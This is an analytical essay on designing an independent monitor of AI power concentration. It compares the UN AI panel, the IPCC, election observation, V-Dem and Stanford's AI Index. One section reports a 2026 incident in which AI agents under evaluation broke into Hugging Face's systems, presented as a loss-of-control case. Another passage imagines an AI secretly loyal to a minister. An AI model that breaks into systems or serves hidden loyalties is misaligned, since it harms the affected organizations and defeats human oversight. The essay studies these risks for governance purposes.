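| Chip supply | At several stages, one company has 80% or more of the world market | Regular updates and each company's major customers |
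| Models | In 2025 US institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese ones 35 and all others 13; 91% of the total came from the private sector | Who owns or influences each developer |
| Access | Developers gave models that excel at finding software flaws only to selected organizations | How developers chose them, and how long others waited |
| Surveillance | AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations | Which ones do so, and under what legal limits |
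| Political power | Concentration could lead to authoritarian capture, regulatory capture and weaker accountability | Evidence that any of this is happening, and where |

The commercial findings are well supported but mostly familiar. The political warnings are important because experts from rival countries broadly agreed on the text. But the report says little about how authoritarian capture would happen and does not try to measure it. One passage describes power as "dangerously concentrated" and then gives figures on deepfakes of women and the share of leading AI researchers who are men. Those figures show inequality between men and women, not whether AI is moving power into fewer hands.

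The Panel calls the institutions needed to assess AI's capabilities and risks "embryonic". AI companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The Panel also wants developers to give national statistical agencies more data, so that countries can track AI's effects on jobs, companies and the distribution of income. All this strengthens the case for an independent monitor, although the Panel does not propose one.

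It also lists seven areas where evidence is weak, including AI's effects on jobs, its supply chain and the effectiveness of existing rules. Power concentration is not on that list or among the subjects the Panel named for future briefs, which include the environment, child safety and financial markets. Both lists give only examples, so the Panel could still take up the subject.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the Panel pays too much attention to what AI might do and too little to the people in charge of it. Tucker and colleagues see a similar bias toward frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they say matches the research interests of prominent members. They also object that the Panel criticizes developers for assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers. The last objection would apply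 to almost anyone writing about frontier models, but the Panel could have explained how it accounted for this reliance.

A related dispute concerns remedies. The Panel suggests that the secretary-general's proposed Global Fund on AI might help countries pool their resources. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, published in Tech Policy Press, replies that a country can build its own data centers and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. A monitor would need to track that dependence separately from a country's domestic computing capacity.

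### The first thematic brief

On September 21, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel warned that stopping this incident did not show that people could control more capable agents.

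The brief shows that the Panel can respond to an event within months and name the companies involved. The Panel released it before final editing, in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York. The brief also separated what the incident showed from what might happen later, as a monitor should. But its subject was AI escaping human control. A brief on power concentration would have to address who controls AI, which is more likely to divide a panel whose members include employees of large technology companies and nominees of rival governments.

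### What government approval buys, and what it costs

Supporters and critics have both called the Panel an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research since 1988, but it gives governments a much larger role than the Panel does. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the full report and can reject changes to the summary that the evidence does not support.

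| | UN AI panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | UN General Assembly | 195 member governments | British government |
| Secretariat | UN digital technology office, with other UN bodies | Hosted by the World Meteorological Organization | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Governments' role in the text | No approval | Line-by-line approval of the summary | Comments from advisers whom governments nominate |
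| Pace | Every year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years for a full assessment | About once a year, with shorter updates |

Governments find it harder to disown a finding they have approved. In 2021 every member of the IPCC, including the large oil exporters, approved a summary stating that human influence on the climate was unequivocal. A government that later disputes this has to explain why it agreed. But approval offers limited protection. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary.

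Government editing can make a scientific summary much less candid. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, governments edited an IPCC summary, removing charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained that they had also cut about three-quarters of its section on international cooperation. The material remained in the full report, which fewer people read.

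A table of AI power by country, or a sentence about authoritarian capture, would probably meet the same resistance as those emissions charts. The United States or China could hold up the whole summary until the passage was removed. Requiring government approval therefore seems a bad choice for a monitor of power concentration, because governments would have the most reason to weaken the findings about themselves. Letting them publish signed objections alongside the report would let them respond without giving them a veto.

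Even a panel that does not need approval may not write candidly, though. The Panel's passages on surveillance and authoritarianism name no government. When it discusses election interference, it describes cloned recordings of "a sitting Head of State" without naming the person or the country, and it identifies Romania's annulled election only in a footnote. The Panel may have wanted to avoid taking sides, but a monitor that left out names could not tell readers whose power was growing.

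The International AI Safety Report is organized differently. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first global AI safety summit in 2023. An interim version came out in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a page from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT). Experts write the report and have the final say on its content. The 2025 edition included a section on market concentration, so the report has already touched on the subject.

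Britain sponsors the International AI Safety Report, so the General Assembly could close the UN panel without ending the report. But the two are less independent than their sponsors suggest. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel also cites the report for one of its main arguments, that policymakers may have to act before the evidence is clear. Agreement between the two therefore does not amount to two separate confirmations.

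### Money, audience and the 2027 review

The General Assembly asked the secretary-general to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged outsiders to contribute. Its resolution would let an AI company contribute, as long as the UN made the gift public. The Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The Panel says it could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel does not state the amounts or any conditions, or separate money from help in kind. They recommend pooling donations so that no donor can connect its money to a particular report.

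*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, and the Panel had published its brief on the OpenAI incident four days before the article appeared. Still, a donor with money in AI companies would have more at stake in a brief about who owns and controls them than in one about an incident.

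The same resolution created the Panel's main audience, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days. At the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, Bengio said that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests were largely setting AI's speed and direction, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. The next is due in New York in May 2027. The Panel's co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can question them on these occasions, but they don't have to respond to the Panel's findings.

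The Assembly may decide whether the Panel continues, and under what conditions, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, more than a year before members' terms end. If the Panel published a critical report shortly before the review, it could lose votes, particularly among governments that now support it mainly because they hope for help with AI. China, for example, has urged the Panel to treat countries' capacity to develop and use AI as a core issue.

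### A brief now, or a standing monitor?

A brief on power concentration looks feasible now. The Panel needs nobody's permission to write one, it has published a warning that the brief could expand on, and at least one of its co-chairs takes the subject seriously. Research on compute, partnerships and access to models is good enough to support one. The brief could cover civilian government as well as companies, and list the questions the Panel could not answer because the evidence was military or secret.

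Oweke points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That matters more for a disputed political subject than for a security breach, so the Panel should publish its method and let members record dissent. In February, Britain asked the Panel to publish how it would use evidence and handle disagreements. The preliminary report says only that members broadly agree and need not endorse every point.

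Turning the Panel into a standing monitor would be much harder. Its members are part-time volunteers from many countries who meet mostly online, and they have no staff to collect data. An annual report is also slow for this subject. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for the 12 months between reports, the length would grow by a factor of between

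2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

Even the slower rate would give a factor of more than 1,000 over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's. Nobody should expect the trend to hold that long, but the calculation shows why that timetable would not suit AI.

More frequent reports would help. Before the Assembly settled the Panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each working group publish a report and then an update six months later. The Panel could probably adopt a similar schedule for its thematic briefs if it had the money and staff. Even then, the Panel would have no legal power to obtain data and no right to examine armed forces.

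Only the General Assembly could widen the Panel's mandate, but governments that reopened the text could also narrow it, as they did with military AI in the summer of 2025. The Panel would do better to publish a brief on power concentration under its present rules, preferably before the 2027 review, so that the findings are public when governments decide the Panel's future.

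## Election observers and other bodies that judge governments

Unlike the UN panel, election observers name a government and publish a judgment of it, often the day after the vote, without asking for its approval. Election observation is the longest-tested way for outsiders to judge people in power, and its results are mixed. Good observers seem to reduce cheating at the places they visit, but some observers endorse flawed elections, and governments have learned to cheat less visibly or to invite friendlier observers.

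### An observation mission step by step

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. Its human rights office, ODIHR, has observed more than 400 elections in 30 years, according to *Monitoring the Ballot* (2025). ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook* sets out a common procedure for its missions:

1. The government invites observers. Every OSCE state promised to do so in the Copenhagen Document of 1990.
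2. A few experts visit before the election and recommend what kind of mission to send. A full mission covers election day across the country, while the smallest examine only two or three issues.
3. A core team arrives six to eight weeks before the vote to study the law, the campaign and the media. Long-term observers work in pairs in the regions.
4. Short-term observers, often several hundred of them, arrive a few days before the vote. They visit polling stations, fill in the same form at each one and watch the count.
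5. The mission publishes a preliminary statement, usually the next day.
6. About two months later, ODIHR publishes a final report with recommendations.

The OSCE's election-monitoring office, ODIHR, publishes its reports without needing any government's approval. In 2007 Russia and several allies proposed capping missions at 50 observers and having OSCE states discuss reports before publication, but other members refused. But the states appoint ODIHR's director and set its budget by consensus, and they lend it most of its observers. In July 2020 objections from a few governments left the director's post vacant for about five months, though ODIHR continued to observe elections.

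### The 2005 Declaration of Principles

Observer organizations agreed on common standards at the UN in October 2005, in the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which dozens of them have endorsed. Under the declaration, an organization should send a mission only if it has guarantees that observers can go where they need to, talk to anyone and publish without interference. It should not accept money or logistical support from the government it is observing. If its presence would lend legitimacy to a clearly undemocratic election, it should either stay away or say publicly that its presence does not imply approval.

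Only the organizations themselves enforce the declaration. Duke Today's *In Search of Free and Fair Elections* (2012) reports that the political scientist Judith Kelley found that many of them failed to live up to it. An employee at one organization told her by phone that they had the report she wanted in hand, but that the official answer was that it did not exist.

### Why governments that cheat invite observers

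In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the UN and the Organization of American States to observe an election, and both replied that they lacked the facilities. By 2006 international observers were present at more than 80% of the world's elections, including many that leaders intended to rig.

*The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011) argues that inviting election observers began as a way for governments to signal that they were democratic, and later became expected of them. Governments that wanted the aid, investment and prestige that came with appearing democratic began inviting observers, and others copied them. Eventually people assumed that a government that refused observers was hiding something, so even governments that planned to cheat found it safer to invite observers and try to fool them.

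Something similar may have started among AI companies, since OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic did. But Hyde's account depends on rewards. Companies would have less reason to keep admitting evaluators if customers, insurers and governments treated companies that refused just as well as those that agreed.

### Do observers reduce fraud?

Hyde used Armenia's presidential election of February 2003 to test whether observers reduce cheating. The incumbent, Robert Kocharian, was responsible for most of the cheating in that election. OSCE staff gave each team of observers a list of polling stations, chosen to cover the country without overlap. The staff did not know how voters at each station were likely to vote, so the assignment was close to random. If observers had no effect, Kocharian should have done equally well at the stations they visited and the ones they did not.

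Kocharian averaged 54.2% of the vote at polling stations that observers did not visit and 48.3% at those they did, a difference of 5.9 points. In the runoff two weeks later, the difference was 2 points. His runoff share was also about 4 points lower at stations that observers had visited only in the first round, perhaps because officials thought the observers might return.

Observers visited about 42% of stations in the first round. If their visits cost Kocharian 5.9 points at each one, they lowered his national share by roughly

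0.42 × 5.9 ≈ 2.5 points

Kocharian officially received 49.48% of the vote, just short of the majority needed to win outright, so the observers may well have forced the runoff, which he then won.

Observers were not assigned to polling stations perfectly at random. They reached 70% of stations in the capital but only 28% in one rural region. Kocharian's vote share was still 5.5 points lower at observed stations after Hyde adjusted for urban stations and for those near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory he came from. Hyde later assigned observers at random in Indonesia's 2004 election, where few people expected ballot stuffing. Villages assigned to observers gave the incumbent about 6.5% more votes, although observers reached fewer than a quarter of those villages. A fall in the incumbent's vote is therefore good evidence of deterrence only when researchers know who is cheating.

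Observers may also change how governments cheat. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, Armenia's leaders responded to the OSCE's criticism by relying on biased media coverage and pressure on government employees, and their 2007 election got a passing grade. The article summarizes a study of 944 elections that found high-quality observation was "robustly associated" with later declines in the rule of law. This correlation does not prove that observers caused the declines, but a monitor of AI power would run the same risk. If it tracked only ownership stakes, for example, companies could gain influence through cloud contracts instead.

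### When observers endorse flawed elections

Kelley (2012), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, collected data on 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of them with international observers, and coded documents from more than 600 missions. She classed an organization as high quality if it criticized at least half of the highly problematic elections it observed. Outside established democracies and some special cases, such as elections after wars or coups, the results were:

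| Observers present | Power changed hands | Acceptable election |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 35% | 61% |
| Low quality | 15% | 49% |
| None | 12% | 48% |

Low-quality observers made almost no difference. The table probably exaggerates the effect of high-quality ones, because governments that plan to cheat have a reason to avoid them.

Even experienced organizations can be lenient. Kelley (2009), in *D-Minus Elections*, studied 591 missions and found that their verdicts reflected not only the quality of the election but also the interests of member states and donors, and fears of violence. Small nonprofits criticized more freely than large intergovernmental bodies, which had more money and political influence. Dodsworth, in *Double standards*, found that Western observers were too lenient in sub-Saharan Africa, partly because they tolerated flawed elections that improved on previous ones.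 Observers broadly praised Kenya's 2017 election weeks before the country's Supreme Court annulled it.

The OSCE has a better record than these cases might suggest. *25 years of election monitoring in Europe* (Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve) compared its reports with experts' ratings and found that they agreed closely, and more so over time, though strategic interests caused some bias.

Kelley also warns against organizations judging work they have invested in. In Bosnia in 1996, the OSCE assessed an election it was also supervising. An evaluator that helped an AI company design its safeguards and then graded them would have the same conflict of interest.

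### Friendly observers

Governments can also invite observers who will praise them. Researchers call these "zombie" observers, meaning groups that are neither willing nor able to report fraud. *Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) identified 141 organizations that observed national elections between 2000 and 2020. Low-quality groups attended about 23% of elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality observers stayed fairly stable. Countries that had close ties to Russia, or belonged to regional organizations of mostly authoritarian states, were more likely to host low-quality groups.

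Election observers reached conflicting conclusions about Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020. The OSCE concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political climate had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, wrote in a ten-page report that the election was competitive, open and free. A third group declared that the election met the OSCE's own standards.

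Friendly observers can help a government without convincing everyone. Sunn Bush and colleagues cite research showing that protests are less likely when observers disagree than when they all criticize an election. Voters may also judge observers by where they come from. In Tunisia, Arab League observers did more for an election's credibility than observers from the EU or the United States, even though the latter used better methods.

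AI companies and governments could cheaply use the same tactic against a monitor. For example, a company accused of controlling a rival's access to computing power could pay for a friendlier study with a similar title. A monitor could make the tactic less effective by regularly publishing how accurate each group's past findings had turned out to be.

### The dispute over Bolivia

Observers can also be too quick to allege fraud. In Bolivia's October 2019 election, President Evo Morales needed a 10-point lead to avoid a runoff. Officials stopped publishing the quick count with about 84% of votes in and Morales ahead by just under 8 points. When they resumed nearly a day later, his lead was just over 10. The Organization of American States (OAS) observer mission expressed surprise at a "drastic and hard-to-explain change", and the government asked the OAS to audit the election.

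On November 10 the auditors reported that they could not validate the result. Morales promised a new election but resigned the same day, after the head of the armed forces urged him to step down. More than 30 people died in the unrest surrounding the election and his departure.

The OAS's final report described forged tally sheets, computer servers outside the official system, and an implausible surge for Morales in the last 5% of votes counted. The OAS argues that the forgeries and hidden servers discredit the result whatever the statistics show, especially since Morales passed the 10-point threshold by only about 35,000 votes.

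Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez found that most of the shift toward Morales occurred because late results came disproportionately from rural areas and regions that favored him. They also found that errors in method and coding had produced the apparent surge at the end. Other critics argue that the OAS never showed that the remaining irregularities changed the outcome, and point out that Morales's party easily won the new election in 2020. That vote had a different candidate and took place a year later, so it is weak evidence about the first count.

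The criticism of the statistics is convincing, but it does not explain the forged tally sheets. Kelley's study put the OAS among the high-quality observers, but her measure rewards willingness to criticize a bad election without penalizing false alarms. A monitor of AI power would need to record both missed abuses and false alarms. It should also release its data and code with any statistical accusation, so that others can find mistakes before anyone acts on it.

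### The Venice Commission and International IDEA

The Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, reviews laws and constitutions. Governments appoint its members, mostly legal scholars and judges, but the members act in a personal capacity. A country's government or parliament can request an opinion on its laws. Council of Europe bodies, the EU and ODIHR can also request one, so a government cannot always prevent a review. Constitutional courts can ask for advice on a case.

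A few members study the law, usually visit the country to hear from the government and its critics, and write a draft opinion. The government can comment on the draft before the full commission discusses, adopts and publishes the opinion. Opinions are not binding, but governments cooperate because approval helps them answer critics and because the EU and the European Court of Human Rights take the opinions seriously.

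A government may also miscalculate when it asks for an opinion. In December 2015, Poland's foreign minister requested one on changes to the country's constitutional court. The commission replied in March 2016 that crippling the court endangered democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The Polish government rejected the opinion, but the EU cited the commission's work when it began a formal case against Poland in 2017.

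International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization based in Stockholm, rates democracy in countries every year, including its own members. It applies the same indicators to every country, using data from other sources, some of it expert judgments. In 2021 it classified Brazil and India, both members, as backsliding democracies.

International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026), released in September, found that nearly half of its 30 indicators for the United States had fallen to their lowest levels since the data began in 1975, including judicial independence, press freedom and the effectiveness of the legislature. The report attributed the decline partly to the concentration of executive power. These lows are relative to the country's own past, not to other countries, and they do not show whether AI played any part. But judicial independence and an effective legislature are two of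 the checks on executives that a monitor would need to follow. In January, the United States had announced that it was leaving both International IDEA and the Venice Commission.

### Refused missions and the 2026 US midterms

Governments can restrict observers without banning them. For Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, ODIHR's experts recommended sending 500 observers. Russia would accept only 60 from the whole OSCE, citing the pandemic, and ODIHR canceled the mission. In 2024 Russia did not invite ODIHR to its presidential election.

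The United States invited no OSCE observers to its midterm elections of November 2026. The OSCE had observed 12 federal elections there since 2002, and ODIHR (2026) called the decision inconsistent with the Copenhagen Document. *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (Heilprin, 2026) reports the White House's reply that American citizens would observe American elections. *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms* (Hindustan Times, 2026) likened the United States to those two countries. The comparison is only partly fair, since American courts, parties, journalists and citizen groups also watch elections. *USA* (2026), by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, notes that American organizations that had long observed elections abroad turned to elections at home.

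Huseman (2026) reported in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* that voting went smoothly, with only the usual small problems. But CIVICUS's main complaints were about the months before, and included error-prone federal citizenship checks, attempts to restrict postal voting and armed agents questioning voters. Long-term observers exist to assess such claims, and ODIHR would have compared the rules with those of earlier elections. Its absence left a gap in a series that went back more than two decades.

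The standing invitation did not get observers into the country, but it made their exclusion a visible breach of a promise.

### What a monitor of AI power could copy

AI companies and governments could make a similar promise to admit a monitor at fixed intervals. The monitor could use the same published questions everywhere, as ODIHR does with its forms, so critics could check whether it treated one company more harshly than another.

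The declaration's rule on money is stricter than the practice of private AI evaluators. If it applied to them, METR would have to give up its free tokens and its office space at Anthropic.

Other features of election observation do not apply to a monitor of AI power. Elections have a set date, so observers know when to arrive and the public has a reason to listen, whereas power gained through AI can build up at any time. A monitor could set its own deadlines by publishing regular reports, with extra ones after major events such as a large partnership between developers or an emergency law that expands a ministry's use of AI.

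Observers also benefit from watching thousands of similar places. If 10% of polling stations have serious problems, a team that visits 50 at random will almost certainly find at least one:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

If one AI system in 1,000 is secretly loyal to a minister, a random check of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it. A monitor would have to choose the systems that mattered most, which would expose it to accusations of bias.

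Secrecy is harder to overcome. Election observers mostly watch things that happen in front of voters and party representatives. Governments have sometimes let foreigners inspect military sites under arms control agreements, but those inspectors counted troops and tanks, and counting would not show whose orders a military AI system follows.

Election observers have begun to study AI, but mainly as a campaign tool. For example, *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* (Brothers, 2026) offers citizen observers a guide to monitoring generative AI in elections. ODIHR would be a poor host for anything broader, because Russia and the United States could each block its budget. International IDEA could more easily add AI to its yearly ratings, although it would depend on other organizations for the data.

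The Venice Commission's method of reviewing laws may transfer best, because most laws are public even when the systems they govern are secret. Legal experts could examine who is legally allowed to command AI used by the police or army, whether courts can review its use, and whether officials can refuse an unlawful instruction. Courts and opposition parties should be able to request an opinion, since a government that meant to abuse the law would be unlikely to ask for one.

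## University and nonprofit indicator projects

Some of the best-known measures of political power come from researchers with no legal authority. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, rates about 180 countries every year and publishes the scores without asking any government for permission. A monitor could use V-Dem's methods to assess things that can't be counted, such as whether courts can still restrain a leader who relies on AI. Other research groups already publish data on AI companies. But all these projects depend on grants and gifts, and some have taken money from companies that a monitor would watch.

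### How V-Dem turns opinions into scores

V-Dem's staff look up plain facts, such as election dates. For questions that need judgment, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, describe this process:

1. Scholars write questions with a description for each possible answer. On political killings, for example, 0 means that the state kills opponents systematically and 4 means that it never does. The team spent two years refining the original questions and tried them out in 12 countries.
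2. V-Dem recruits at least five experts for each country and topic, usually including three or more citizens or permanent residents. It rejects people with close ties to political parties, senior officials or politically affiliated think tanks.
3. The experts work separately. They rate each year online and state how confident they are in each rating.
4. Some experts also rate a second country or a set of invented cases, which shows how strict they are compared with other experts.
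5. A statistical model combines the ratings.

V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret and won't confirm or deny that a particular person took part, because some experts live under governments that might punish them. Secrecy also makes it harder for a government to lobby the people who rate it, which matters because international organizations use the scores.

The model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score educational tests. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that each country has a true value *z* that experts perceive with some error. Each expert also has personal thresholds, τ, that separate one rating from the next. The probability that an expert gives rating *k* is

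P(*k*) = F((τₖ − *z*)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − *z*)/σ)

Here σ is the size of the expert's typical error, and F is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. Suppose a country's true value is 1.0, and three invented experts rate it from 0 to 4:

| Expert | Gives a 3 when the perceived value is | Typical error | Chance of 0 or 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient and careful | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | under 1% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
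| Strict and careful | 1.2 to 2.2 | 0.5 | 5% | 60% | 34% | 1% |
| Lenient and careless | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.0 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 40% |

Two careful experts will probably rate the same country differently if one is stricter than the other. A simple average would therefore make a country look worse if it happened to get strict experts. V-Dem's model uses all the ratings to estimate each expert's thresholds and typical error, then adjusts for strictness and gives less weight to experts with larger errors.

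V-Dem publishes a range with each score. Under its model, the true value has a 68% probability of lying inside that range. The range widens when experts disagree or when few of them rated the country. V-Dem also converts scores back to the original scale. If a country has a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being a 3 under the model, the converted score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9.

V-Dem's method of combining indicators would also suit a monitor. Its index of electoral democracy has five components, including clean elections and freedom of expression. The index is the average of two numbers, the components' weighted average and their product. If every component scores 0.9, the index is 0.75. If the score for clean elections then falls to 0.1, the weighted average falls only to 0.70, but the index falls to 0.38. Multiplication would keep high scores elsewhere from hiding insecure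 funding, as the averages in Gilardi's index can. It also suits measures of checks on power, because a free press does not make up for an army that obeys one person.

### Who runs V-Dem and who pays

Five principal investigators from universities in Sweden, Norway and the United States form V-Dem's highest decision-making body. *V-Dem Organization and Management v16* (Coppedge, Gerring et al., 2026) also describes a steering committee and regional centers around the world. The institute in Gothenburg collects and processes the data. No government appoints any of these people, although the Swedish state pays for much of the work through its research council and universities.

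V-Dem also separates its data from its commentary. Its annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), states that the views in it are its authors' and not the project's. Critics can therefore reject the report's conclusions and still use the scores.

The 2026 report severely tested V-Dem's freedom to publish. V-Dem (2026) reported that the United States' liberal democracy score had fallen by 24% in a year and its rank from 20th to 51st, and it described a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. At the OECD, American officials could have tried to negotiate the wording of such a finding.

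V-Dem has a strong reputation but weak finances. *V-Dem*, an article by NAISS, Sweden's academic supercomputing service, reports that several grants were running out and that the Swedish Research Council, V-Dem's main funder, had reduced its support. V-Dem cut its budget from SEK 25 million in 2024 to around SEK 15 million (about $1.5 million) in 2025. Staffan Lindberg, then its director, said that seven or eight full-time staff could keep producing the data. The cuts mainly threatened research, especially on V-Dem's methods.

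In March 2026 V-Dem was still operating normally, but with few people to spare. It published data for 182 countries on schedule, a month after Steven Wilson succeeded Lindberg as director. The 2022 edition of *The V-Dem Measurement Model* lists 20 headquarters staff, the 2025 edition 14 and the latest edition 11. The core team was Wilson and seven others, two of them part-time, so V-Dem was already close to Lindberg's minimum.

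New grants only partly help V-Dem, because they pay for particular studies, while a yearly dataset needs core funding. V-Dem reports that two of its research projects won money from the Swedish Research Council on November 20, 2025. On the same day, the council funded only 11 of 223 applications for research on democracy and resilience, according to its *Decision published* (2025).

Losing experts can also distort the data. V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* warn that when fewer than five experts answer a question, a country's score can change significantly just because some experts have left. A monitor that lost funding, and experts with it, could therefore report a shift in power that had not happened.

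### The dispute over expert bias

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned whether the world had become less democratic. Most evidence of a decline came from expert ratings, so they looked at indicators that need less judgment, such as how well incumbents do in elections, since leaders who increasingly rig the system might be expected to lose less often. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become biased, perhaps because of gloomy news about democracy, or that leaders might be undermining democracy in subtler ways. They acknowledged that they could not rule out a major decline that only human judgment can detect.

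V-Dem's model offers limited protection against bias that its experts share. It can correct for one strict expert, but it treats each expert's strictness as fixed over time. If every expert became stricter in the same year, its scores would show every country becoming less democratic.

A group of V-Dem researchers replied that several tests had found no sign of growing pessimism among the project's experts. They also argued that "objective" indicators contain hidden judgments, such as whether a journalist died because of their work. The nonprofit Freedom House, in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributed the disagreement to how wide a range of indicators each side used. Election results are a narrow measure, since a leader who controls television may win even when votes are counted honestly.

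Later work supports a position in between. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used easily observed facts to predict what the expert-based scores should be. They found a decline that began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested. Three of the four authors work on V-Dem, which makes this partial concession more persuasive. But their method assumes that the old relationship between facts and scores still holds, so it would understate the decline if leaders had switched to abuses that leave fewer traces.

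Little and Meng wrote in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had wanted to provoke a debate about better research, not to settle how democracy had changed. The philosopher Crasnow's *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025) argues that the dispute depends partly on what people mean by objectivity, and separates three aspects of it. A monitor should therefore publish expert ratings alongside observable facts and investigate when they diverge.

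### Rating AI power

V-Dem's rule on impartiality would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier AI, because they work or used to work for developers, own shares in them, or depend on them for research funding. Many experts on military AI have similar ties to governments. Where V-Dem cannot find enough impartial experts, it looks for people with a variety of views. A monitor would probably have to do the same for most of its questions.

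Bias from industry ties is hardest to correct when most experts share those ties. Suppose four of the five people rating a company have worked in the industry and are all somewhat lenient. The model would base its estimate of a normal rating mostly on those four, and might treat the fifth as too strict. A monitor could reduce this risk by asking all its experts to declare their ties in confidence and publishing scores with and without the ratings of experts who have ties.

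The monitor would have one advantage over V-Dem. There are only a few leading AI developers, so every expert could rate all of them, whereas most of V-Dem's experts know only one country and just 12% have rated others over a long period. The monitor could then check whether former employees of a company rated it more favorably than its rivals. Invented cases would also help, because experts who might hesitate to criticize a real company could rate a fictional one freely.

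Protecting experts' anonymity would be harder for a monitor than for V-Dem, which has thousands of experts, because only a few dozen outsiders may know how a particular company makes decisions. V-Dem publishes individual ratings without names so that others can check its work. A monitor might have to show individual ratings only to approved researchers, in private, because companies could otherwise guess who had given them a low score.

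V-Dem would be a good place to start monitoring governments. It already has a survey on the internet and politics, and Wilson told V-Dem (2026) that he wants to recruit experts on digital politics and cybersecurity. V-Dem could add a few questions about whether courts can review the state's use of AI, whether officials can refuse an unlawful order that an AI system passes on, and whether leaders use AI to watch their opponents. Experts could judge the courts' power of review from laws and court cases. They would know much less about whose orders a military AI system follows, but a wide range around the score would at least show their uncertainty. V-Dem rates countries, so another project would have to rate companies.

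### Stanford's AI Index

The AI Power Disparity Index paper favors Stanford's AI Index as a home because people already trust its data. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published the ninth edition in April 2026. A monitor hosted there could reach a wide audience, since the previous edition appeared in more than 440 news stories in its first week (Stanford HAI, 2025).

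The AI Index mainly compiles other people's data. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) credits seven organizations with supplying data, including Epoch AI, the consultancy McKinsey, and the software platform GitHub and professional network LinkedIn, both owned by Microsoft. Compiling is quick and covers many topics, but if a supplier stopped sharing its data, the AI Index could not easily replace it.

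Companies also have a role in its governance. Five of the 18 members of its steering committee list jobs at companies, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a third-party summary, lists Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) among the funders of the 2026 edition. HAI also runs a corporate partner program that has funded more than 50 research projects.

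None of this shows that companies have changed a finding. The 2026 report criticizes developers for withholding information and warns that frontier systems are increasingly concentrated among a few organizations. But a committee with members from Anthropic and Google should not approve the method for measuring those companies' power. If the AI Power Disparity Index moved to Stanford, it would need its own board and funding.

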